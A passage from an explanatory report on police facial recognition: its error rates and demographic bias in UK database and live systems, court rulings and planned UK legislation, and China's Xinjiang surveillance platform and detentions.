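A rough calculation suggests that, at the lower threshold, about 41 per cent of searches may have returned only the wrong people. It assumes that the two thresholds were 0.8 and 0.9, and that police pictures were as good as the laboratory's. The higher threshold would then find about 92 per cent of the people who were in the database. Since it returned possible matches in 14 per cent of searches, only about 15 per cent of searches would have been for people in the database. The lower threshold returned possible matches in 56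 per cent of searches, so the other 41 per cent would have been for people who weren't there. With blurred pictures the answer could be very different, because the higher threshold would also have rejected many correct matches. Police could find out by recording whether each possible match proved correct.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At 0.75, the false positive rate for Black women was 38.5 per cent.

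Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the police inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition searches, and to run one before closing any investigation with a usable image. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

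### Human checks as a safeguard

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025. Its main defence is that people, not the algorithm, decide whom to investigate, and that two people look at every match before police act on it. Police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of this, and the Home Office asked the inspectorate to examine the system. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

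Several police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces, wrote in a joint statement from their association, APCC (2025), that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design" and that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, doubted that courts would accept convenience as a reason for tolerating bias.

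Checking by eye does remove mistakes, but it is hard because the software has searched 19 million photographs for the strangers who look most like the suspect, and the operator has to reject all of them. Police can cause trouble for someone without arresting them, and nobody knows how many innocent people officers have questioned after a false match.

The inspectors reported in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises their findings. Officers had sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without enough checks, and forces did not always record their searches, which makes mistakes hard to trace. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. This suggests forces had not gone back to the threshold that returned matches in only 14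 per cent of searches.

### The replacement algorithm

The police were also using an old version of Cognitec's software, 5.5. Cognitec released it in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by the time the results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national face-matching service.

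The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports much better results for Idemia's algorithm than for Cognitec's on the same pictures. The right person came first in all 3,513 searches. On Idemia's scale, which is not comparable with Cognitec's, no stranger scored above 3,051 and no correct match scored below 3,981. Any threshold between those two scores would therefore have produced no errors for any group in the test.

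Differences appear again outside the gap. At a setting of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women, although the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant with so few volunteers. At 7,727, the software found Black women in 90.2 per cent of searches and Black men in 95.3 per cent, a significant difference. A Home Office spokesperson said the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", but this is true only at some settings.

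Even in the gap, the evidence is limited. If the searches are independent, 3,914 of them without a false match imply, by the 3/n rule, an error rate below about 0.08 per cent. Only about 590 of the searches were for Black women, so the bound for that group is higher, at roughly 0.5 per cent, and even that is optimistic because the searches used repeated pictures of the same 60 women. The gap may also shrink in a database of 19 million photographs, because a larger database will usually contain a closer lookalike.

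The Home Office planned to try the algorithm in police work in early 2026 and expected to introduce it that year. The inspectors reported in November that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the laboratory's evidence will inform the recommended settings. It also says that police can consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy", so they could lower the new threshold as they did the old one.

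### Live systems and NIST's evaluations

The National Physical Laboratory (2023) also tested the live facial recognition algorithm from the Japanese company NEC that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. It found settings with no statistically significant differences between groups, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that, with a list of 178,000 faces, there were no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 or higher and eight at 0.60 to 0.62. Eight false positives are too few to reliably reveal even a twofold difference between groups, so the lack of a statistically significant difference does not establish that the groups face equal risks.

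Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* summarises a test of an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight, using watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 faces. Differences were not significant at thresholds of 55 and 63, but the summary does not report the same for 50, the lowest threshold compared. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told MPs that the NEC test was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system". The Cognitec results suggest that a test's findings may also be limited to the threshold and kind of picture used.

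The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a much larger programme, in which developers from around the world submit algorithms for repeated testing. One part tests how well the algorithms judge whether two pictures show the same person, and another tests how well they search large databases. In 2019 Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST reported on 189 algorithms. When comparing pairs of pictures, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have this problem with Asian faces, so training data may be part of the cause. In database searches, false positives were most common for African American women. The Home Office could therefore have known what to look for before it upgraded the police software in 2021.

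Accuracy has improved since then, and Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between leading developers in database searches were narrowing in August 2026. But differences between demographic groups persisted in the September 2026 comparisons of pairs of pictures, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. CaraComp cites an extreme case from March 2025, in which the best-ranked system's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The ratio compares two small groups at opposite extremes, and the absolute rates may be low for both, but a system with a good overall ranking can evidently still have large differences between groups.

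NIST's results help a police force choose a product, but NIST does not license algorithms or set the thresholds police use. British law requires public authorities to have "due regard" to equality but does not specify an acceptable error rate. The council that raised the threshold in 2024 represents the people who wanted it lowered, and nobody outside policing had to agree to the reversal. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government promises an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Such a body could have prevented the 2024 reversal only if it had seen the laboratory's results immediately and had the power to refuse a lower threshold.

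## Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition more often than any other British force. A live deployment starts with a list of people police want to find, unlike a search of the Police National Database. The Met ran three deployments in 2020, 23 in 2023 and 231 in 2025, according to Zoë Garbett's *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026). Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology.

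### A Wednesday in Wood Green

On 18 March 2026 the Metropolitan Police scanned faces on the High Road in Wood Green, north London, for five and a quarter hours. The numbers for that day come from the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), and the rules come from a High Court judgment, Holgate and Farbey's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026).

An officer first has to apply in writing and give a permitted reason for using the cameras. In Wood Green the reason was that the area is a "crime hotspot". The Met divides London into hexagons with sides of 200 metres. It scores each one on how many crimes happened there over three years, how serious they were and on how many days they happened, and takes account of the neighbouring hexagons. A hotspot is in the top quarter of its police district for either its crime rate or how fast that rate is rising.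 A superintendent or more senior officer then decides whether the deployment is proportionate, though an inspector may do so in urgent cases.

Officers put together a watchlist no more than 24 hours before a deployment. At a crime hotspot, they may include people suspected of the kinds of crime common there, suspects in any serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and some people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders. The Wood Green list had 17,338 faces.

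The software, made by NEC, compared each passing face with the list at a match threshold of 0.64. When a face scored below the threshold, the system deleted its template at once and blurred the face on the operator's screen. About 31,360 faces passed the cameras that day, and 22 of them set off an alert.

After an alert, specially trained officers compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. Under the Met's policy, an alert alone is not enough reason to arrest, search or detain anyone, so officers should first make other checks. The Met later classed 19 of the Wood Green alerts as correct, one as correct but unconfirmed, and two as false. Officers made ten arrests, dealt with one alert in another way and took no action on the other 11. They must delete the watchlist within 24 hours and the video within 31 days, with a few exceptions for the video.

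### How often the software is wrong

Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Met scanned 3,147,436 faces. The software produced 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and officers made 962 arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003 per cent, which is the rate per face:

10 ÷ 3,147,436 ≈ 0.0003%

An officer who has just received an alert needs a different number, the share of alerts that are wrong:

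10 ÷ 2,077 ≈ 0.48%

A passer-by had about a 1 in 315,000 chance of setting off a false alert, and about one alert in 208 was false. Both results are very good. The rate per alert depends on how many wanted people walk past, so it can be much worse where few do. In Cricklewood in August 2026, one of six alerts was false. Neither rate includes missed matches, and the Met's deployment records do not show how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised.

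The low error rate is probably due largely to a stricter threshold. The threshold was 0.6 until June 2024, and the Met raised it in two steps to 0.64 that July. From January to early September 2024, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, roughly ten times the later rate. Camera locations also varied, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement.

Results in 2026 have been similar. By 16 October the Met had scanned about 4.6 million faces and confirmed 17 false alerts, or one per 270,000 faces. It also counted about 50 alerts as true without confirming them. If all of those were wrong, there would be about four times as many false alerts, still a low rate per face.

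Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met responded that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Even a sample of ten can show a significant imbalance, but that depends heavily on what share of the passers-by were Black. If the share was 40 per cent and everyone had the same risk of being falsely flagged, the chance of eight or more Black people among the ten would have been about 1 per cent. If the share was half, the chance would have been about 5 per cent.

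The makeup of the watchlist also affects who is wrongly flagged. Most false matches are between people of the same ethnic group, so a list with many Black faces will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The National Physical Laboratory found no significant differences between groups in this software at suitable settings, but the watchlist could still have this effect. Garbett also points out that the Met uses the cameras disproportionately in areas with more Black, Asian and mixed-race residents than the London average. The Met says it uses them where crime is high.

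### Ten million faces a day

Even a very low error rate leads to regular mistakes if police scan enough people. Suppose cameras across London scanned 10 million faces a day, slightly more than one for each resident. At the Met's rate per face, they would produce

10,000,000 × 10 ÷ 3,147,436 ≈ 32 false alerts a day.

Officers decided not to stop four of the people flagged in the ten false alerts. If they did equally well on the larger scale, they would wrongly stop about 19 people a day, or 7,000 a year. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the number of false alerts could plausibly be from 15 to 58 a day.

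A longer watchlist could increase the errors much more. The Met's watchlists held roughly 16,800 faces in January 2026, and at that length its error rate implies about one false match in five billion comparisons. The table applies this rate to longer lists, including one of all 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database.

| Faces on the watchlist | Chance of a false alert per passer-by | False alerts in 10 million faces |
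|---|---|---|
| 16,800 | 1 in 315,000 | 32 |
| 168,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 320 |
| 19 million | 1 in 280 | 36,000 |

This calculation assumes that the threshold, cameras and picture quality stay the same, and that errors rise in proportion to the list's length. The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of the Met's software supports the last assumption for short lists. At a threshold of 0.6, a list of 1,000 faces produced a false alert for one passer-by in 60,000, and a list of 10,000 for one in 6,000. But 19 million is more than a thousand times the length of today's lists, so the pattern is unlikely to hold exactly. Starting instead from the average list between September 2024 and May 2025, which had 15,537 faces, would change the calculation's last figure slightly, to one in 257.

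In practice, police with such a long list would raise the threshold, and the software would miss more of the people they most wanted to find. The police would also get a huge number of correct alerts for people who were once arrested but are not currently wanted.

### Correct alerts that lead to no arrest

False alerts are only a small part of the cameras' effect on people whom police do not arrest. Garbett reports that in 2025 officers stopped 925 people after an alert and took no further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. There were so few false alerts that most of the 925 must have been on the watchlist. Many were probably under court orders and found to be obeying them.

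At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used live facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other 79 had been correctly identified but had done nothing that justified an arrest.

Such checks can protect people. In July 2025 the cameras flagged a registered sex offender in Lewisham whose court order banned him from hiding his internet history. Officers found that he was hiding it with a private browser, and he went to prison for 20 months. Without the alert, they would have had no particular reason to check his phone that day. However, the order was 14 months old. Garbett argues that courts imposed many such orders before live facial recognition became common and may not have foreseen how often it would lead to checks.

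Officers do not have to give people a record when they stop and talk to them, with or without facial recognition. Garbett asked the Mayor of London whether people stopped after an alert could have one, for instance to explain to an employer why they were late, and he replied that this was not required. Records would also make it easier to find out how these stops are distributed and how long they last.

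### Did the cameras reduce crime in Croydon?

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. It attached them to street furniture such as lampposts and monitored them remotely, with officers nearby to respond to alerts. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Home Office reports 173 arrests, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also cites Met figures showing that crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls were 21 per cent lower.

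The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. Some had evaded police for a long time, including a man arrested at the 2025 Carnival who had been wanted by the courts for almost ten years. Between the start of 2024 and January 2026, live facial recognition in Croydon led to 249 arrests, and 193 of those people were charged or cautioned.

The fall in crime is much weaker evidence, because the Home Office gives no comparison area. If crime in similar town centres fell by 9 per cent over the same period, the cameras could explain only about 1.5 percentage points of Croydon's 10.5 per cent fall. If crime rose in those centres, the cameras' effect could be larger than 10.5 points. The Met also tends to choose places where crime is unusually high, and crime in such places often falls back towards normal whatever police do.

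The fall in crime is harder to interpret because the cameras were used so briefly. The Met's records list 12 deployments on North End, Croydon's main shopping street, between January and March 2026. They lasted about 51 hours, a little over 2 per cent of the time. Any deterrent effect would have to come mainly from people's uncertainty about when the cameras were on. The arrests could also have reduced crime if they removed a few very active offenders. The extra officers could have reduced it too, and might have had much the same effect without cameras.

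A proper evaluation would compare Croydon with several similar centres before, during and after the trial, and check whether crime moved to nearby streets. Researchers have done this for ordinary security cameras. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Eric Piza and colleagues, 2019) combined 40 years of studies and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime.

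In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues studied 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. They found that homicide and other serious violence fell in cities whose police adopted facial recognition, relative to other cities. But American police mainly use the technology to search stored pictures after a crime, so the study provides little evidence about whether live scanning of shoppers in Croydon works.

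The Mayor told Garbett that the Met does not calculate the specific costs of live facial recognition because it uses the cameras as part of wider operations. The Met also would not tell her how many officers attend. In 2023 it put the cost of hardware and software at £500,000. Staff probably cost far more over time, and without knowing the staff cost, nobody can tell whether the same officers would catch more people by knocking on doors.

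The Metropolitan Police planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that cameras on Oxford Street were due to start in December.

### What Bridges decided

Parliament has never passed a law specifically about live facial recognition. Police rely on their general common-law duty to prevent and detect crime, together with data protection, equality and human rights law. The courts have therefore had to decide how detailed a police force's own rules must be.

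The first major case concerned Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who objected to South Wales Police scanning his face in Cardiff. He lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The appeal judges held that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One category on the list was "other persons where intelligence is required", and the rules contained no criteria for choosing a location. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check whether its software was biased.

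However, the judges rejected Bridges's argument that the scans were disproportionate. They held that the scans had a negligible effect on a passer-by who was not on the list, partly because the system deleted the data almost immediately. They added that the number of people scanned did not give this effect more weight.

That reasoning works better for a single scan than for a permanent network. A person who walks past one van on a Saturday loses very little privacy, but someone who passes fixed cameras on every trip to work loses more, especially if police later connect more cameras or keep more data. Some harms are also collective. If the cameras keep a thousand people away from a demonstration, the harm to public debate is greater than the sum of the harms to each of them.

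### The case of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge station. He is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people out of violence. Facial recognition software had mistaken him for his brother, whom the courts wanted for breaching bail. The brother was accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list, but they still questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking police records on his brother and seeing a picture of his passport on his phone. *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, states that the officers held him for almost 30 minutes even though he had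 shown them several identity documents. The group's director, Silkie Carlo, witnessed the stop.

The software's mistake was understandable, because brothers often look alike. The more serious failure was that the human check, which police present as the main safeguard, did not end the matter quickly once the officers had doubts. By contrast, the Met says that in the year to September 2025 its officers wrongly stopped six people, spoke to each for less than five minutes, and arrested none.

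Thompson and Carlo sued. The Met began reviewing its rules in March 2024 and published a new policy that September. Thompson then settled his claim over the stop itself for a sum of money, and the two claimants challenged the new policy instead. It allows the cameras for these purposes:

| Purpose | Where | Main groups on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | In the hotspot, or on routes into it within about 300 metres | Suspects in locally common or serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, some people under court orders |
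| Missing-person hotspot | The same | Everyone the Met is looking for as missing |
| Major event with a likely threat, or critical infrastructure | Within about 300 metres, or near the closest transport | People with terrorism convictions, suspects who threaten public safety, people banned from the area |
| Specific intelligence | Where the person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people, victims of serious crime |

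The Met's record for 2026 lists 295 deployments up to 16 October, of which 280 were for crime hotspots and 15 were for events such as Carnival and football matches. None was specifically for missing people or based on intelligence about one person, though supporters of the technology often mention these uses first.

### What the High Court left open

In April 2026 the High Court ruled for the Met. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, concluded that the policy's rules on purpose, people and place, taken together, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants objected that officers could choose a hotspot based partly on "operational experience". The judges replied that this meant the Met's collective knowledge of crime in London rather than one officer's hunch.

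The two sides also disagreed about how much of London the policy covers. The claimants' expert, the mathematician Martin Utley, estimated that 85 per cent of the Met's area was in a hotspot or on the way to one, or 62 per cent if he counted only roads and paths. The Met put hotspots at 25 per cent of London, and the parts of those hotspots where it could place cameras at 7.6 per cent. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because, in their view, the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful.

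That is a sound answer to the legal question, but the definition of a hotspot is relative. If crime halved everywhere in London, a quarter of each district would still qualify, so even quiet districts have hotspots. Outside Richmond station in October 2026, the cameras scanned about 3,500 faces and produced two alerts and no arrests.

The judges also accepted that a hotspot's watchlist may include some people with no connection to the place, such as anyone wanted by the courts. They reasoned that if a list already contains some people police may look for there, adding others does not intrude further on innocent passers-by. This overlooks false alerts, which rise with the length of the list, as laboratory figures quoted in the judgment show. The effect is small at present, since halving the watchlist might have prevented about five of the ten false alerts in a year. But the judges' argument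 would justify a list of any length, and the extra errors from a list of millions of faces would matter a great deal.

The lists are already long compared with the number of people identified from them. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that took part in the case, analysed 130 deployments. On average, each one identified only 0.06 per cent of the people on its list, or about nine out of 15,500. Garbett compares this to trawling for fish. The Met could reply that adding a name takes almost no resources and sometimes helps catch a dangerous person far from home.

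The claimants chose not to raise proportionality, perhaps because they thought Bridges had made it too difficult. The judges declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, or the possibility of linking the software to ordinary security cameras. They also reached no conclusion on whether the Met reuses the same watchlist in different places, and found the arguments about race too thin to affect the result. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) similarly attributes the significant questions left unanswered to how narrowly the claimants framed their case.

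The Met's Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the ruling "a significant and important victory for public safety" in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. It was a smaller victory than he suggested. The High Court decided that the Met had adequate rules, and its *Press Summary* (2026) stresses that the court was not concerned with the technology's merits as a policing tool.

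On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants were set to appeal. In *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, Big Brother Watch asks for donations to pay for it.

### The government's planned law

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced that it would create a specific law on police facial recognition, after a public consultation. An independent watchdog would advise on standards and oversee how police use this and future technologies. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Police would also have to follow a new legal code of practice, and independent testers would have to check their systems for bias by age, gender and race.

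These plans would fill some gaps. The Met currently writes its own policy, authorises its own deployments and publishes its own results. A watchdog could require forces to record missed matches and stops that don't lead to arrest, and could commission the evaluation that Croydon lacked. It would also be able to seek injunctions, which is a stronger power than making recommendations, but injunctions are for extreme cases and will probably not affect everyday choices about thresholds and watchlists.

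The announcement does not say how large a difference between groups the bias tests will allow. Testing only the software would miss the effects of the watchlist and the choice of streets. A better rule would require police to test a system at the threshold they use, with a watchlist of realistic length and composition, and to repeat the test when any of these changes.

The proposed limit on deployments looks weak. The new law would let police use facial recognition only when officers "believe wanted people could be present in an area". With more than 18,000 people on the watchlist, that is true of almost any busy street in London. Bridges's lawyers had asked for a stricter test, a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought would be there. The courts did not consider it necessary, but Parliament could still require it.

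Supporters quoted by the Home Office include Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who expects the technology to catch many more criminals if an officer makes the final decision and there is independent oversight. The industry group techUK also welcomed clearer rules. Big Brother Watch had urged the Met in June to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament had legislated. The government is instead spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales, so police will have many more of them by the time the law takes effect.

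On 20 November, Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised a new trial in which 100 Metropolitan Police officers carry handheld devices that can scan a person's face on the street. The force had previously stated on its website that it did not use this form of facial recognition. A handheld scan affects far fewer people than a camera on a busy street, but the officer chooses whom to scan, so rules about watchlists and hotspots would not prevent discrimination in that choice.

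### Would hotspot deployments be legal in the EU?

The EU's AI Act does not bind British police. If it did, most of the Met's hotspot deployments would not fit the Act's exceptions for live use, because their watchlists can include people suspected of theft, criminal damage or immigration offences. A police superintendent's approval would not normally be enough to authorise a deployment either.

Some deployments could be redesigned to comply. Police who had good reason to expect a murder suspect at a particular station could ask a judge for permission to look for that person there. Carnival might qualify if police had intelligence about a planned attack, but not simply because it attracts large crowds. In both cases the watchlist would be far shorter than the Met's.

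A British law modelled on the EU's stricter rule would also have prevented the check that sent the Lewisham sex offender to prison, because his breach is not on the EU's list of crimes and officers did not suspect it until they stopped him. It would have prevented many arrests for theft and missed court dates too. The Met cites a survey in which 85 per cent of respondents supported live facial recognition, but according to the BBC, the question mentioned serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. The survey therefore gives Parliament little guidance on whether Londoners also want police to scan them to find shoplifters.

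## China's public security systems

The Metropolitan Police use cameras to find people whom officers have already put on a watchlist. In Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, police also have software that flags people for investigation. It combines records of where people travel, whom they phone and how much electricity they use. Officials have sent many of the people it flagged to detention camps.

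### One identity number, many records

Chinese police can link so many records because most of them carry the person's national identity number. Every citizen has a national identity card and needs it for many everyday services, such as getting a phone number. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the Ministry of Public Security began linking police databases across the country in about 2000, through its Golden Shield Project. A few years later the ministry adopted "intelligence-led policing", a model that British police had pioneered in the 1990s. Once software can match a face on a camera to an identity photograph, police can add the time and place to that person's record.

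Local governments buy much of the equipment. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The paper's averages imply that local police across China bought about 17 million surveillance cameras over roughly six years.

Purchases do not prove that all these systems work together. The app that officials use in Xinjiang prompts them to record whether a missing person has left the region. Human Rights Watch points out that a fully connected national system would presumably already contain that information.

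### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

A state-owned military contractor, CETC, built Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of its phone app, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the code. The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries and devices that detect nearby phones. Officials enter more data during home visits, including people's height to the centimetre, their blood type and the colour of their car. The platform then sends officials "investigative missions".

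| What the platform detects | How it knows | What the official has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the owner buys petrol for a car | Petrol stations read number plates and identity cards | Find out why the names differ |
| A household uses an unusual amount of electricity | Meter readings | Choose a reason, such as renovation, or record that there is "no explanation" |
| A phone goes "off-grid" | Location data | Find out why |
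| A person of interest reaches a checkpoint | Identity card, face or phone identifier | Collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them at once |

The app also lists 36 types of people who need special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Most of the rules that Human Rights Watch found were simple, such as one calling for an investigation if a car's driver is not its registered owner. But James Mulvenon, an American specialist in Chinese government documents, has called the platform a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgement with AI. Human Rights Watch has better evidence about the app because it read the code, but it could not examine the central system, and no outsider knows how much machine learning that system uses. This may not matter much, since simple rules are enough to produce long lists of suspects when the state records so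 much.

### From a flag to a camp

In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published leaked instructions for running the camps, along with four secret bulletins about the platform. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that in one week of June 2017 the platform gave officials in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons", or roughly one in 400 residents. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. They placed another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were temporarily unable to detain 5,508.

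Officials could not check everyone, because some people had moved away, some did not match their identity documents, and some had died and somebody else was using their papers. The Party command called these cases "risks within risks" and ordered a more thorough search, though they may have been mistakes. Another bulletin, No. 9 (2017), flags 4,122 people for opening and closing an account at least three times with the same identity card.

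China's government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Mulvenon considered them authentic because they matched the format of other classified Chinese documents in every detail. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a separate leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it.

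One woman on the list, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T, was sent to a camp for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number, and the list gives their length in seconds. When researchers rang the number, her sister answered. Other people were on the list because they had studied the Quran without permission, switched off their phones repeatedly, or belonged to a generation that officials distrusted. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10 per cent of cases, but did not accuse any of these people of committing or planning violence. About four in five of them were merely related to someone under suspicion.

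It is harder to establish how far the software itself determined who was detained. An official told Human Rights Watch that local areas had quotas for arrests, so officers also detained people who drank or argued with neighbours. Later, officials grew tired of the endless tasks, asked leading questions such as "you were working the fields?" and recorded that everything was fine. The Party leadership had ordered a campaign of mass detention, and would probably have filled many of the camps without the platform. The software helped officials find people to detain and supplied reasons they could record.

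In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims "may constitute international crimes, including crimes against humanity" (ISHR, *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*). China replied that the assessment "distorts China's laws and policies" (WorldECR, 2022). Two years later the office believed that many of the problematic laws and policies remained in force (WorldECR, *UN OHCHR on China*, 2024).

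### What better accuracy would have changed

Ms T was sent to a camp for talking to her sister, and the platform's information about her was correct. A laboratory test confirming that the platform recorded calls precisely and recognised Uyghur faces as well as any others would not have prevented her detention.

More accurate software would have helped a few people. Officials detained one person on the Aksu list after somebody else used that person's lost identity card. But many of the errors in the June bulletin protected people, at least for a while. If the platform had matched every name, phone and address correctly, officials could have found more of the 5,508 people they had failed to detain.

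The main objection to the platform is that officials locked people up without trial for lawful behaviour, which fails the human rights test however well the software works. Nor can anyone test how well the platform predicts terrorism, because detention makes it impossible to know which of the people it flagged would have stayed peaceful. Many of its categories also can't be checked against facts. An engineer can measure how often software mistakes one face for another, but not how often it wrongly labels someone "generally untrustworthy".

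### Terrorism, missing children and public support

Riots in Xinjiang's capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several cities, according to ICIJ. In 2019 the Chinese embassy in London said there had been no terrorist incidents in Xinjiang for three years. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the government controls information about the region. If it is true, the platform may have contributed, but so may the mass detentions, checkpoints and thousands of extra police. Even if attacks fell, that would not show that the government needed to detain people for using WhatsApp.

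The benefits are easier to accept elsewhere in China. In 2021, police reported that a national campaign had found about 11,000 missing or abducted children, some after decades. The campaign used DNA and facial recognition, but the total does not show how many cases depended on each. Police recorded only 0.46 homicides per 100,000 people in 2023, one of the lowest rates in the world. But the official rate had roughly halved between 2000 and 2010, before facial recognition was good enough for street cameras, so the technology can explain only part of the decline. As with the Met's figures for Croydon, a fall in crime is weak evidence of the technology's effect without a comparison.

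Many Chinese people seem to approve of facial recognition. In a survey of 6,633 internet users for *Between Security and Convenience* (2021), Genia Kostka and colleagues found that 67 per cent of respondents in China accepted it, compared with 50 per cent in Britain, 48 per cent in the United States and 38 per cent in Germany.

People may not answer such questions honestly if they fear the government. Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). They gave some respondents a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal an opinion on any single statement. Half the lists included an extra statement supporting the Communist Party, and the difference between the average counts for the two kinds of list gives the share who agree with it. Support was over 90 per cent when the researchers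 asked directly, but between 50 and 70 per cent with the lists.

Censorship also affects what people know. In an experiment with Chinese students, Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao (2022) found that support for the government's social credit systems, which reward and punish behaviour, fell when students learned that the state could use them for repression. A majority in China probably accepts facial recognition for ordinary policing, but the surveys provide no evidence that Uyghurs accept the platform.

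### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

Beraja and colleagues asked whether Chinese officials buy facial recognition to control unrest, and whether it works. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial recognition companies. They then compared each prefecture (the administrative level between province and county) with itself over time.

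When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is, about 18 extra events led to about 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter.

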